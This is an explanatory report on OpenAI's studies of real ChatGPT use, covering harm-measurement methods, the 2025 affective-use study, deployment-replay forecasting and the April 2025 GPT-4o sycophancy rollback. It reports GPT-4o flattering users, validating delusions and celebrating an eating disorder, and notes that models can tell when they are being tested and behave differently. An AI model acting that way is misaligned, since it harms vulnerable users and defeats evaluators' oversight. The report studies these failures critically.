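# OpenAI's studies of real ChatGPT use and what they show about harms

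## How harms are measured in real conversations, and why the method is disputed

OpenAI, an American AI company, released the chatbot ChatGPT in late 2022. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) reports that ChatGPT had more than 900 million users by September 2026, and that some of them treat it as a therapist or a friend. Plaintiffs in several lawsuits partly blame an overly flattering model, GPT-4o, for users' suicides. One dispute is whether evidence that a chatbot behaves badly should come from production data or from constructed tests. Production data are the records of real users' conversations with a deployed model. In a constructed test, researchers design a scenario or a set of prompts and see how the model responds.

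OpenAI published four accounts of real use in 2025. Phang, Lampe and colleagues' *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (March), a joint study with the MIT Media Lab, paired an analysis of emotional conversations with a randomized controlled trial. In May, OpenAI published a postmortem of a GPT-4o update that had made ChatGPT flatter its users. In *How people are using ChatGPT* (September 15), the company announced the paper "How People Use ChatGPT", which sorts conversations by what people want from them. *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 27) estimated how many users show signs of a mental health crisis.

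### From a private chat to a percentage

The March and September studies both rest on conversations that no researcher read. The procedure runs roughly as follows.

1. The researchers draw a sample. For the September paper they took about 1.1 million conversations from May 2024 to June 2025, as Harvard's summary of it explains.
2. Software strips out details that could identify the user.
3. A classifier labels what remains. Here a classifier is a language model with instructions to read a message or a conversation and answer a question about it. One prompt in the March study asks whether the chatbot's message contains a pet name such as "honey", and the model must answer yes, no or unsure.
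4. The researchers keep the labels and not the text. They may still tie labels to an internal user number, as Phang and colleagues did, so that they can follow the same person over weeks.
5. They add up the labels and publish totals.

The studies' privacy protections don't extend to ChatGPT as a whole. Cox reported that OpenAI hires hundreds of contractors to read real users' chats and rate the replies to improve the model. The contractors don't see usernames, but OpenAI acknowledged that they can still see sensitive details.

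### One behavior, several rates

A published figure depends heavily on what the researchers count. Suppose that in one week, 1,000 people each hold ten conversations of ten messages. Ten of them talk about suicide, each in one conversation, and five messages in each of those conversations mention it. The prevalence of suicidal talk (the share of cases that show it in a given period) is 1% of users, 0.1% of conversations and 0.05% of messages. If ten different people do the same each week, the share of users over four weeks rises to 4%, while the other two shares stay the same.

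None of these is the true rate, and which one to use depends on the question. Someone planning a crisis service needs the number of people affected, while someone studying how much of the model's output goes wrong needs the number of messages. One company's share of users can't be compared directly with another's share of conversations, and a tiny share of messages doesn't prove that few people are affected. In OpenAI's October estimates, the share of weekly users with possible signs of psychosis or mania is about seven times the share of messages with such signs.

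Errors also depend on whether researchers judge whole conversations or single messages. Suppose a classifier wrongly flags one message in 1,000, independently each time, and researchers flag any conversation that contains a flagged message. A ten-message conversation then has about a 1% chance of a false flag, and a 200-message conversation has about an 18% chance. Long conversations would look more troubled than short ones even if they were not. Phang and colleagues noted this bias and ran a separate analysis to adjust for it. Judging messages one at a time can miss signals of risk that are "spread across messages", as OpenAI put it when describing a later safety feature.

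### Counting rare events

When a classifier looks for something rare, even a small error rate can produce more false flags than correct ones. In a hypothetical group of 1,000,000 users, 1,000 are in crisis. A classifier that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else would flag 900 users correctly and 999 wrongly.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| In crisis | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
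| Not in crisis | 999 | 998,001 | 999,000 |
| Total | 1,899 | 998,101 | 1,000,000 |

The classifier flags 90% of real cases (its recall), but only 47% of the cases it flags are real (its precision). Reporting the flagged share as the crisis rate would therefore give 0.19% when the true rate is 0.10%.

Researchers can correct for this if they know the error rates. Let q be the share of users flagged, r the recall and f the share of unaffected users whom the classifier wrongly flags. The true prevalence is then p = (q − f)/(r − f), which here is 0.10%. But the correction is sensitive to small errors in f. If a team took f to be 0.05%, it would calculate a prevalence of 0.16%, and if it took f to be 0.15%, it would calculate 0.04%. To estimate f precisely, people have to check a large number of ordinary conversations by hand, which the privacy design discourages.

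False positives also make changes over time look smaller. If the number of people in crisis fell by half, the number flagged would fall by only 24%, from 1,899 to about 1,450. In a footnote to its October post, OpenAI concedes that it has to accept some false positives to catch a useful share of the unsafe conversations, much as a test for a rare disease may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

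### The case for real conversations

Production data record what people and models actually did and roughly how often, while test writers have to guess. A study from Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, illustrates what they might miss. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analyzed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from December 12 to 19, 2025. They call a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgments are not authentically their own, or their actions conflict with their values. Transcripts seldom reveal anyone's values, so the researchers mostly measured the potential for disempowerment, by assessing whether a conversation could distort the user's beliefs or whether the user handed moral judgments or value-laden decisions to the model.

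A small model first screened out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated the rest on a four-level scale from none to severe and wrote summaries of the behavior, which software clustered. Severe potential to distort beliefs appeared in 0.076% of conversations. Severe cases of the other two kinds were rarer, but each appeared in more than one in 10,000 conversations. About one conversation in 300 showed a severely vulnerable user. Around 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with less than 1% of those about software development, which accounted for about 40% of use.

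In one cluster of conversations, users sent romantic messages exactly as Claude had written them, then immediately returned for the next one. Some expressed regret, saying things like "it wasn't me". The classifiers found signs that users had acted against their own values in 0.018% of conversations and had adopted distorted beliefs in 0.048%. Sharma and colleagues think these rates are probably lower bounds, because people who regret a conversation often do not return to tell the chatbot.

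The percentages may be imprecise. The researchers compared Opus's ratings with human labels and found over 95% of them within one level, which is a loose standard on a four-level scale. If a person rates a conversation moderate and the model rates it severe, that counts as agreement. Severe cases are so rare that a modest number of these errors could change their measured rate a lot. The researchers warn against reading the results as high-precision estimates. They also looked at conversations one at a time, so the study does not show what share of *users* had conversations like these.

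Another argument for using production data is that models can often tell when someone is testing them, and may behave differently as a result. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, write that this awareness has already influenced the results of alignment evaluations, which test whether a model acts as its developers intend. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (June 2026), asked OpenAI's GPT-5.2 to sort transcripts into tests and real conversations. It classified 99 to 100% of the transcripts from traditional tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of those from real conversations.

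Real conversations with a model can be checked for safety only after people have started using it. Williams and colleagues, who work at OpenAI, tried to get around this by replaying conversations with earlier models. They cut each conversation just after one of the user's messages, had the unreleased model write the next reply, and used a classifier to check that reply for misbehavior. They used the share of bad replies to forecast how often the model would misbehave after release, then compared the forecast with real traffic. The study used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, leaving out business customers, temporary chats, conversations with attached files and users who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data.

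The forecasts were useful but uneven. When the rate of a misbehavior changed by at least half after a release, the replays predicted the direction of the change in 12 of 13 comparable cases, while OpenAI's existing set of hard prompts did so in 7. The typical forecast was off by a factor of 1.5, according to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), and the worst one for GPT-5.4 was off by a factor of 21. Across all 20 kinds of misbehavior, the replays were not significantly more accurate than assuming GPT-5.4 would behave like the model before it.

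There is a bigger gap for the harms that concern OpenAI's 2025 studies. The classifiers judged single replies for faults such as forbidden sexual content or lying about using a tool. Williams and colleagues report that simulating several turns did not noticeably improve their estimates in early experiments. But emotional reliance (attachment to the chatbot at the expense of a user's relationships, well-being or obligations) presumably builds up over weeks, so replaying one reply would show little of it.

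### What real conversations leave out

Some harms are too rare to appear in a sample of conversations, and others have not happened yet. OpenAI says its replays cannot be expected to measure anything that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages, and people may use a new product in ways that do not appear in old conversations. For the same reason, OpenAI said in October 2025 that it does not rely on real-world measurements alone for mental health emergencies. Before release, it also runs constructed tests, which it calls "offline evaluations", using scenarios chosen because they are likely to make the model fail.

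OpenAI has since made the distinction between the two methods less clear. Its *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max* system card, a safety report that accompanies the model, describes "Production Benchmarks", whose conversations represent difficult examples from real use. Drawing on real use makes these tests more realistic, but they don't measure how often harms occur. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking* system card states that their error rates do not represent average traffic.

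Classifiers also detect only the harms they are designed to detect. OpenAI at first missed the scale of its users' disturbing conversations, although the records existed, according to New York Times reporting in Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. Its investigators were searching for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but not yet for self-harm or psychological distress. OpenAI researchers have since tried a broader method, in which a model searches for conversations where the user grows more upset and then assesses whether ChatGPT contributed. This would help detect visible distress but would miss a user who is happily deluded.

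Users' approval is a poor measure of harm. In Anthropic's feedback data, conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than the average conversation, and so did those in which users seemed to have adopted false beliefs. OpenAI had a similar problem with its GPT-4o update. The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions* reports that the update did well in A/B tests (trials that give some users the new model and others the old one) because people came back more often, while staff who tried it warned that it was too flattering.

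It is also hard to tell from real conversations what caused a change. Sharma and colleagues found that disempowerment potential in the feedback data rose between late 2024 and late 2025, with a sharp increase around June 2025, shortly after Anthropic released two new models. The models may have been worse, users may have grown more willing to confide in Claude, or a different group of people may have started leaving feedback. The researchers do not choose among these explanations. When researchers give two models the same prompts in a constructed test, any consistent difference in the replies comes from the models. But such a test can't show how the replies affect people. That requires an experiment on people, which is why the March 2025 study included a trial.

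The last objection concerns access to the data. Labs usually cannot share private chats, so, as OpenAI researchers acknowledge, the most informative evidence about models "is often available only to the labs that built them". As a partial remedy, they propose that outsiders replay WildChat, a public collection of conversations whose users agreed to their release. In the experiments of Williams and colleagues, forecasts from WildChat missed the real rates by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private data. That is reasonably accurate for chats from 2023 and 2024, but measuring the error required OpenAI's private records.

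Other outsiders study conversations that users share with them. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, examined more than a million words of one man's delusional exchanges with ChatGPT, with the man's permission. In *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis*, Adler (2025) found that OpenAI's safety tools repeatedly flagged the chatbot's messages. One case cannot show how common this is, but it does show that a company can have a working detector without acting on what it detects.

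Outside groups also write their own tests. In October 2026, the child safety group Common Sense Media called ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk after its own tests found failures in five areas (Bonifacic, 2026, *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*). Such tests can show that a safeguard fails under given conditions, but measuring how often teenagers meet those conditions requires production data, which OpenAI holds.

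## The March 2025 study of emotional use

OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab studied how often people turn to ChatGPT for comfort or company, which they call "affective use", and whether it harms them. OpenAI's researchers analyzed data from real ChatGPT use to measure how common it was. The two teams also ran a randomized controlled trial, which assigns people to conditions by chance, to look for effects on people. Phang and colleagues describe both parts, and *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives the full results of the trial.

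### Twenty-five classifiers in two tiers

Phang and colleagues built 25 classifiers, called EmoClassifiersV1, to find moments in a conversation where emotion plays a meaningful part. Five broad classifiers check a whole conversation for signs of loneliness, vulnerability, problematic use, self-esteem issues or dependence on the chatbot. Twenty narrower ones detect particular behavior. Twelve cover the user's messages, for example whether the user is seeking support or is distressed when the chatbot is unavailable. Six cover the chatbot's messages, for example whether it claims to be sentient. The other two cover exchanges between user and chatbot, such as a request for a title like "girlfriend" or "husband".

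A narrow classifier runs only if a broad one linked to it has returned a yes; otherwise the software records a no. This saves a lot of computing, because most conversations have little emotional content, but a mistake in the first tier carries over to the second. If the broad classifiers miss a conversation in which someone calls ChatGPT their best friend, the classifier for affectionate language never runs on it.

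The researchers checked each classifier against a small set of internal examples but give no figures for precision or recall. They present the results as descriptive statistics rather than an accurate account of any one conversation. Survey answers gave the labels some support. Among about 400 people with both survey answers and classifier results, those who considered ChatGPT a friend triggered the broad classifiers more often.

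### A small group with most of the emotional use

The platform analysis focused on Advanced Voice Mode, which lets people talk to ChatGPT aloud in real time. The researchers expected more emotional use with speech than with typing. Each day they selected the 1,000 people who had sent the most messages in this mode, and anyone who made the list once stayed in the study. They compared these "power users" with a random sample of voice mode users. They ran about 36 million classifications on more than 3 million conversations.

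In November 2024 they also surveyed both groups and received 4,076 replies, 1,743 of them from power users. The groups gave broadly similar answers, though power users were slightly more likely to consider ChatGPT a friend and to find it more comfortable than talking face to face. Only a minority of either group felt that way. The survey was voluntary and appeared only on the ChatGPT website, so it missed people who talked to ChatGPT on their phones and never opened the site. The voice mode had at first been available only on mobile devices.

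The difference was larger in the classifier results. Power users triggered every classifier more often than the random sample did, and some more than twice as often. Phang and colleagues then looked more closely at about 6,000 power users who held over 80% of their conversations in English. Most of them rarely or never triggered most of the classifiers. Rates rose steeply among the tenth of users with the highest rates, and for a few people a classifier flagged more than half of their conversations.

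The researchers followed power users for up to three months and fitted a straight line to each person's daily rate of emotional cues, including only people with at least 14 days of use. Most lines were flat or sloped downward, but a small group of users showed more emotional cues over time. The study couldn't determine whether the chatbot or something else in their lives caused the increase. The downward slopes are also hard to interpret because people entered the study on a day of unusually heavy use, and many would probably have returned to more typical use anyway.

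### Is emotional use rare?

OpenAI's announcement, *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), lists as its first finding that emotional engagement "is rare in real-world usage". The evidence is that the vast majority of the conversations studied contained no affective cues. But the main analysis covered only English conversations in Advanced Voice Mode, so it left out everything people typed, including the power users' messages.

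Emotional use would probably have looked even rarer in typed conversations. In a preliminary comparison of 398,707 conversations from October and November 2024, most classifiers flagged voice conversations 3 to 10 times as often as text. The study also deliberately included many heavy users, which should have raised the rates further. It is reasonable to call emotional use rare as a share of English conversations.

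It is much weaker as a statement about people. ChatGPT had over 400 million weekly users at the time, so if one in 1,000 had come to depend on it emotionally, that would have been 400,000 people. The real number can't be estimated from the study, because its random sample contained only voice users and its power users were unusual by design. Someone who typed to ChatGPT for hours every night but never used voice mode could not have been in either group. OpenAI did estimate emotional reliance among its weekly users in October 2025.

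### The trial

For the trial, the researchers recruited 2,539 adults in the United States, of whom 981 completed it. Participants received a ChatGPT account running GPT-4o and agreed to use it for at least five minutes a day for 28 days in return for $100. The researchers randomly assigned a third of them to type, a third to talk to a neutral voice instructed to be formal and restrain its emotions, and a third to talk to an engaging voice instructed to express feelings openly and reflect the user's emotions. They also randomly assigned participants to discuss a personal topic each day (such as what they were most grateful for), a practical topic each day (such as budgeting), or whatever they chose. The three modes and three types of conversation made nine groups of about 109 people each.

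Questionnaires measured four outcomes:

- **Loneliness**, from 1 to 4.
- **Socialization**, from 0 to 5, based on how many relatives and friends a person sees, can confide in and can ask for help.
- **Emotional dependence** on the chatbot, from 1 to 5, with statements such as "I always need the chatbot to be available".
- **Problematic use**, from 1 to 5, which covers things like lost sleep and failed attempts to cut down.

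The researchers took their starting values for dependence and problematic use after the first week, so the trial could miss any effect that appeared before then. Those values averaged 1.45 for dependence and 1.20 for problematic use, both close to the bottom of their scales.

The table shows the main estimates from Fang and colleagues, in points on each scale. The first three columns of numbers compare groups after adjusting for time spent with the chatbot. The last column shows the difference associated with one standard deviation more daily use (the standard deviation measures how widely participants varied).

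| Outcome | Neutral voice vs. text | Engaging voice vs. text | Personal vs. open-ended topics | Longer daily use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loneliness (1–4) | −0.040 | −0.034 | +0.032 | +0.034 |
| Socialization (0–5) | +0.012 | +0.030 | −0.012 | −0.054 |
| Emotional dependence (1–5) | −0.074 | −0.114 | −0.058 | +0.106 |
| Problematic use (1–5) | −0.029 | −0.041 | −0.030 | +0.040 |

On these figures, people who used either voice ended up slightly less lonely and less dependent than people who typed. People given personal topics ended up slightly lonelier but less dependent than those who chose their own. Fang and colleagues report that all these differences are statistically significant. But none is larger than about a tenth of a point, and there are several reasons to doubt them.

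Adjusting for time spent weakens the comparison between voice and text. People with the engaging voice used ChatGPT for an average of 6.16 minutes a day, compared with 4.35 minutes for people who typed, so the assigned mode apparently affected how long people used it. Comparing people who spent equal time therefore tends to match keener typists with less keen talkers, which undoes some of the benefit of random assignment. The researchers also had to estimate time from the gaps between messages, and they acknowledge that this method may undercount time spent typing.

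The significance levels also look too strong. Fang and colleagues' published test statistics fit a calculation with 4,905 records, or five per participant, rather than 981 people. Because records from the same person are not independent, this could make the margins of error too small by a factor of up to about 2.2. After a rough correction, the only significant differences left are between the engaging voice and text, in dependence and, barely, in problematic use. The researchers also fitted a second model that accounts for repeated measurements of the same person and found no significant difference between modes or between types of conversation on any of the four outcomes.

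OpenAI cautioned in March 2025 that the findings had not yet been peer reviewed. It also said that the more engaging voice did not lead to worse outcomes than the neutral voice or text. The trial supports this claim for people who talk to ChatGPT for about six minutes a day, but it provides little evidence about people who do so for several hours a day.

### Longer use and worse outcomes

The link between longer use and worse outcomes is more consistent, appearing for all four outcomes in both of the models that Fang and colleagues fitted. But the researchers did not assign anyone to use ChatGPT for longer, so this part of the trial shows only a correlation, as do the findings from the platform.

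Phang and colleagues report a weak correlation (r = −0.217) between how long people used the chatbot and how their socialization changed. Squaring r gives 0.047, so time spent accounts for about 5% of the variation in that change. They also report that one standard deviation more daily use goes with a socialization score 0.054 points lower. The score is the average of answers to six questions, so answering "two" instead of "three or four" to one question lowers it by 0.17 points, about three times as much.

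A weak average link can hide a stronger one among a few people. When the researchers divided participants into tenths by total use, the heaviest users had significant declines in socialization and increases in dependence. But each tenth contained only about 98 people, and even the heaviest user in the trial averaged less than 28 minutes a day.

The cause could also run the other way. Someone who falls out with a close friend in the second week may then see fewer people and talk to ChatGPT more, even if the chatbot did nothing to their social life. Adjusting for how sociable people were at the start doesn't fix this, because the change came later. People who began with less social contact used the chatbot slightly more (r = −0.09), which is some sign that isolated people seek it out. Yet their socialization also tended to improve over the month. Phang and colleagues suggest that this may be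 regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high or low scores to move toward the average when measured again.

The trial had no group that went without a chatbot, so it can compare ways of using ChatGPT but can't show whether people would have been better off without it. Across all participants, loneliness and socialization each fell by about 0.02 points a week, or roughly 0.08 points over the four weeks. Fang and colleagues point out that holidays or the time of year could explain both changes.

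Another problem is that 61% of the people recruited are missing from the results. The researchers excluded those who skipped the daily task three days in a row, returned surveys late or used the wrong mode. The smallest of the nine groups still had 99 people, so no condition seems to have lost far more than the others, but different kinds of people may have left each one. If some participants quit because the engaging voice made them uncomfortable, the results would make that voice look better than it was.

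### Why voice users seemed more emotional

The two halves of the study gave different results for voice. On the platform, voice conversations contained far more emotional cues than typed ones. If speaking aloud caused this, people in the trial who were randomly assigned to a voice should also have shown more cues, but Phang and colleagues found no clear evidence that they did. The chatbot's typed messages triggered the classifiers more often than the engaging voice did, and when Fang and colleagues counted cues message by message, users who typed showed the most emotion overall.

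Phang and colleagues conclude that people who want emotional contact choose voice. If so, the platform figures mostly reflect who uses voice mode rather than its effect on them. This is the most useful result of combining the two methods, because production data alone would have made voice look like the cause.

The trial doesn't settle this point, however. Nearly 70% of participants had never used ChatGPT's voice mode before, and most talked about topics the researchers had set. Fang and colleagues add that typing is more discreet, so people could confide in the chatbot in public. Someone who picks a voice they like and talks to it for months might still grow more attached than they would by typing.

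The engaging voice expressed more emotion than the neutral voice, but users did not clearly express more emotion in return. This is some evidence that a warmer chatbot does not automatically draw people in, at least over four weeks.

A trial like this is also poorly suited to studying the people identified in the platform analysis, whose emotional use stood out even among power users. The 981 paid volunteers probably included few people like them. About 72% had never used a companion chatbot, which is designed to act as a friend or partner. Those who had used one tended to finish the trial more dependent on ChatGPT. Phang and colleagues recommend that future research concentrate on the heaviest users, since harm to a small group can go unnoticed in an average.

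### Testing the classifiers on a delusional conversation

The researchers published the instructions for their classifiers, so outsiders could use the classifiers. In October 2025 Steven Adler, the former OpenAI employee, ran some of them on the delusional exchanges he was studying between ChatGPT and Allan Brooks, a Canadian small-business owner. ChatGPT had convinced Brooks that he had discovered a mathematical formula on which the fate of the world depended. Nolan (2025) reported in *Fortune* that the conversation lasted 300 hours. By comparison, the heaviest user in the MIT trial spent about 13 hours with ChatGPT in total.

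In a sample of 200 messages, the classifiers Adler ran flagged more than 85% of ChatGPT's messages for "unwavering agreement" with Brooks and more than 90% for affirming that he was unique (Zeff, 2025, *Ex-OpenAI researcher dissects one of ChatGPT’s delusional spirals*). Adler argued that anyone at OpenAI who used the company's own tools could have seen the warning signs (Landymore, *Former OpenAI Employee Horrified by How ChatGPT Is Driving Users Into Psychosis*). But he ran the classifiers after the fact, and Zeff notes that it is unclear whether OpenAI was running anything like them at the time.

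The test suggests that the classifiers can recognize a conversation that has gone badly wrong, but it doesn't show how often they would flag harmless ones. For example, a chatbot might also affirm a user's uniqueness when it helps with a job application or praises a poem.

Neither label is among the 25 classifiers that OpenAI used in its platform analysis. They probably come from a later set of 53, which Phang and colleagues also published but ran only on conversations from the trial. The original set mostly detects loneliness, affection and a need for support. Brooks's delusion grew because ChatGPT kept agreeing with a grand, false idea. Stanford HAI, Stanford's institute for human-centered AI, describes the same pattern in conversations its researchers collected, in which a user offers a grandiose or paranoid idea and the chatbot affirms it without pushing back. Someone in that position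 may never ask for comfort or call the chatbot a friend. Even if emotional use was as rare as OpenAI reported, delusional conversations could have been more common than the study's classifiers would show.

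## The April 2025 GPT-4o update and OpenAI's postmortem

The constant agreement that Adler found in the Brooks conversation is a form of sycophancy, a model's tendency to please or agree with users in ways that sacrifice the truth or the users' own interests. About a month after publishing its study of emotional use, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, noticeably more sycophantic. The company withdrew the update within days and explained what happened in a short post on April 29, 2025, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, and a full postmortem on May 2, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*.

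### From rollout to rollback

OpenAI began rolling out the update on April 24 and finished the next day. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced that it had improved the model's intelligence and personality. Users complained almost at once. According to Khaleej Times, one user mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". Another user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations that celebrated hunger and dizziness. ChatGPT's reply included the line "I celebrate the clean burn of hunger", according to DeepLearning.AI's *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, which cites Bloomberg's reporting.

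By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended. To limit the damage, late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version of GPT-4o, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time.

OpenAI rolled back to an update from late March, known internally as GG, according to employees interviewed by the New York Times in an investigation republished by Khaleej Times. Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had complained that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic, and GG was one of them. OpenAI kept it to preserve its gains in math, science and coding. DeepLearning.AI says the restored version dated from November 2024, but the Times interviewed more than 40 current and former employees. If the Times is right,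 the rollback removed the most conspicuous flattery but left hundreds of millions of people with a model that Altman considered too sycophantic.

### How training can come to favor flattery

OpenAI starts with a model that has learned to predict text and trains it to imitate ideal answers. OpenAI then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, OpenAI scores them, and training makes higher-scoring kinds of answer more likely. The score combines several reward signals, which may reflect whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The weight of each signal affects how the model behaves.

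The April update combined several changes, including new ways of using feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In its early assessment, OpenAI said that each change had looked beneficial alone, but that together they weakened the primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". The company did not explain what that signal measured.

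An invented example shows how this could happen. A user asks about a business plan with a serious flaw. One candidate answer points out the flaw and the other praises the plan. The primary signal scores the honest answer 0.8 and the flattering one 0.5. The approval signal, which predicts thumbs-up ratings, scores them 0.4 and 0.9. The approval signal starts with 10% of the weight and the primary signal has the other 90%. Two separate changes to the training recipe would each add 15 percentage points to the approval signal's share.

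| | Honest answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| Neither change (approval 10%) | 0.76 | 0.54 |
| One change (approval 25%) | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Both changes (approval 40%) | 0.64 | 0.66 |

The flattering answer wins only when both changes are made, although each signal's scores for the two answers stay the same. The ranking flips when approval exceeds 37.5% of the weight.

Training makes answers with higher rewards more likely, but not certain. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyzes the standard mathematical model, in which training multiplies the probability of each answer by e^(βr) and rescales the results to add up to one. Here r is the answer's total reward and β is how strongly training favors high rewards. Suppose β is 50 and the model was equally likely to give either answer before this training. It would then flatter the user in 0.7% of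 its answers with only one of the changes and 73% with both, so a team that tested the changes separately would have seen almost nothing wrong.

Both changes in the invented example act directly on the weights. OpenAI has not explained how memory or fresher data would have weakened the primary reward signal, so the example fits the thumbs-up and thumbs-down data better than it fits the other changes.

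Whether people prefer flattering answers seems to depend on who is rating. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, examined three public datasets in which people chose between chatbot answers. In Chatbot Arena, where ordinary users vote, the preferred answer was more agreeable in 28% of cases and less agreeable in 20%, with ties in the rest. This gap of about 9 points grew to 23 when the user had made an invalid claim about a moral or personal matter. In Community Alignment, a dataset meant to capture diverse values across five countries, people chose the less agreeable answer to such claims slightly more often.

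None of these datasets contains ChatGPT's thumbs ratings, but Chatbot Arena is probably the closest, since its voters are also users judging answers to their own prompts. Anthropic also found that users gave more thumbs-up ratings to potentially disempowering conversations, which is consistent with a preference for flattery. Even a modest preference could matter, because training can amplify it. Shapira and colleagues found in experiments that learned rewards often favored agreement with false beliefs, and that such differences in reward shifted the models' behavior in every setup they tried.

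OpenAI reported that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, but said it had no evidence of a broad effect. Bhattacharjee and colleagues placed a matching user profile directly before prompts written to invite agreement, and inappropriate agreement rose by about 7 percentage points across 14 models. The users were synthetic, so the result makes it plausible that memory contributed to the sycophancy in April but doesn't show that it did.

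### Why the review missed it

Before a release, OpenAI runs offline evaluations and safety tests, has experts on its staff talk to the model, and then runs an A/B test on a small number of users. The April update generally did well in the offline evaluations. But none of those that OpenAI used for release decisions tracked sycophancy, even though its Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave, already discouraged it. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users. OpenAI was also researching emotional reliance but had not made that work part of the release process.

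People in the A/B test liked the new model. OpenAI judges these tests by thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. It had just trained the model partly to earn thumbs-up ratings, so a good result was likely and was weak evidence that the model served people better. The test was also unlikely to reveal a fault that improved those measures.

Some of the expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI launched it anyway because users had responded well, and later described that decision as "the wrong call". Accounts differ on how clear the warning was. According to the postmortem, nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing, and some testers were more concerned about tone and style. But three employees told the Times that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had created a Slack channel to discuss the model's sycophancy. If they are right, staff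 had identified the problem before launch, and the postmortem understates what the company knew.

User feedback therefore helped cause the fault, failed to flag it before launch, and then helped reveal it, but the kind of feedback differed. A thumbs-up records one person's reaction to an answer, often an answer about themselves. After the launch, people posted screenshots, and readers who weren't being flattered could see how absurd the praise was. Some users also set out to provoke the model. Two of the best-known examples from "real use", the cereal cafe and the eating disorder, were small tests that users had made up.

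### Real use or better tests?

OpenAI concluded from the episode that its evaluations "won't catch everything" and that real-world use helps it find subtle problems. This is partly right, since the company recognized the problem about two days after the full release. But the A/B test also involved real use, and its results were misleading. Giving a model to more people doesn't help much if the company measures only whether they like it, and in this case OpenAI found the problem after it had released the model to everyone.

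Steven Adler, who had led OpenAI's testing for dangerous capabilities, wrote in *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now?* that OpenAI "hadn't run the right tests". Anthropic had developed a sycophancy evaluation in 2022, so the idea wasn't new. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, argued that OpenAI needs a test for everything in the Model Spec that a model might plausibly violate (Mowshowitz, *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*). Adler also asked what a sycophancy test would have shown. If OpenAI had only checked that the update was no worse than GG, for instance, it would have been comparing the update with a model that was already sycophantic.

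A third view is that OpenAI had the evidence it needed but gave it too little weight. The programmer Simon Willison thinks the biggest mistake was overruling the expert testers on the basis of automated evaluations and A/B tests (Willison, 2025, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*). Mowshowitz would let those testers block a launch unless someone could persuade them to approve it.

The case for better tests is strong for this fault, because users exposed it with single messages that anyone at OpenAI could have written before the release. The case is much weaker for harms that develop over weeks of conversation or that nobody has thought to look for.

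### What the postmortem leaves out

OpenAI did not publish a rate of sycophancy for the April update, the version before it or the version it restored, so readers can't tell how much sycophancy increased. It also did not publish a test that isolates the causes, such as a comparison with the same model trained without the thumbs signal. The company was suitably cautious in writing that the changes "may have played a part". The Times was more definite, reporting that OpenAI's teams traced the problem to giving too much weight to exchanges that users liked. John Pressman, an AI commentator quoted by Mowshowitz, complained that the post was not detailed enough to tell a minor deployment mistake from an emergency.

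OpenAI acknowledged that the model had validated doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions, and that such behavior could raise mental health concerns. The postmortem's largest omission is that it does not estimate how many people this affected or what happened to them. One of the few public hints of the effects on users is an anecdote from Connor Leahy, an AI safety campaigner, who said he received at least ten times as many "universal theories" of intelligence and consciousness per day as usual after the update.

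The more serious cases are hard to connect to these few days because they span months. The Times found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them were hospitalized and three died. By November 2025, OpenAI faced five wrongful-death lawsuits. Adam Raine, a California teenager whose parents sued the company after his suicide, began talking to ChatGPT about suicide in March, before the update. Also in March, Altman and other executives received puzzling emails from people who believed ChatGPT was revealing mysteries of the universe to them. Harmful conversations continued through the summer, after the rollback. The update may have worsened some of these cases, but withdrawing it could not have prevented them all.

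### What OpenAI has done since

In the April post, OpenAI promised to give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction, but not to stop using thumbs ratings as a reward, which Mowshowitz considered the underlying problem. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher, called any use of thumbs-up data risky. Emmett Shear, who was briefly OpenAI's interim chief executive in 2023, argued that a model that games a math reward merely produces bad answers, while one that games user approval learns to manipulate people. OpenAI defends the ratings as often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

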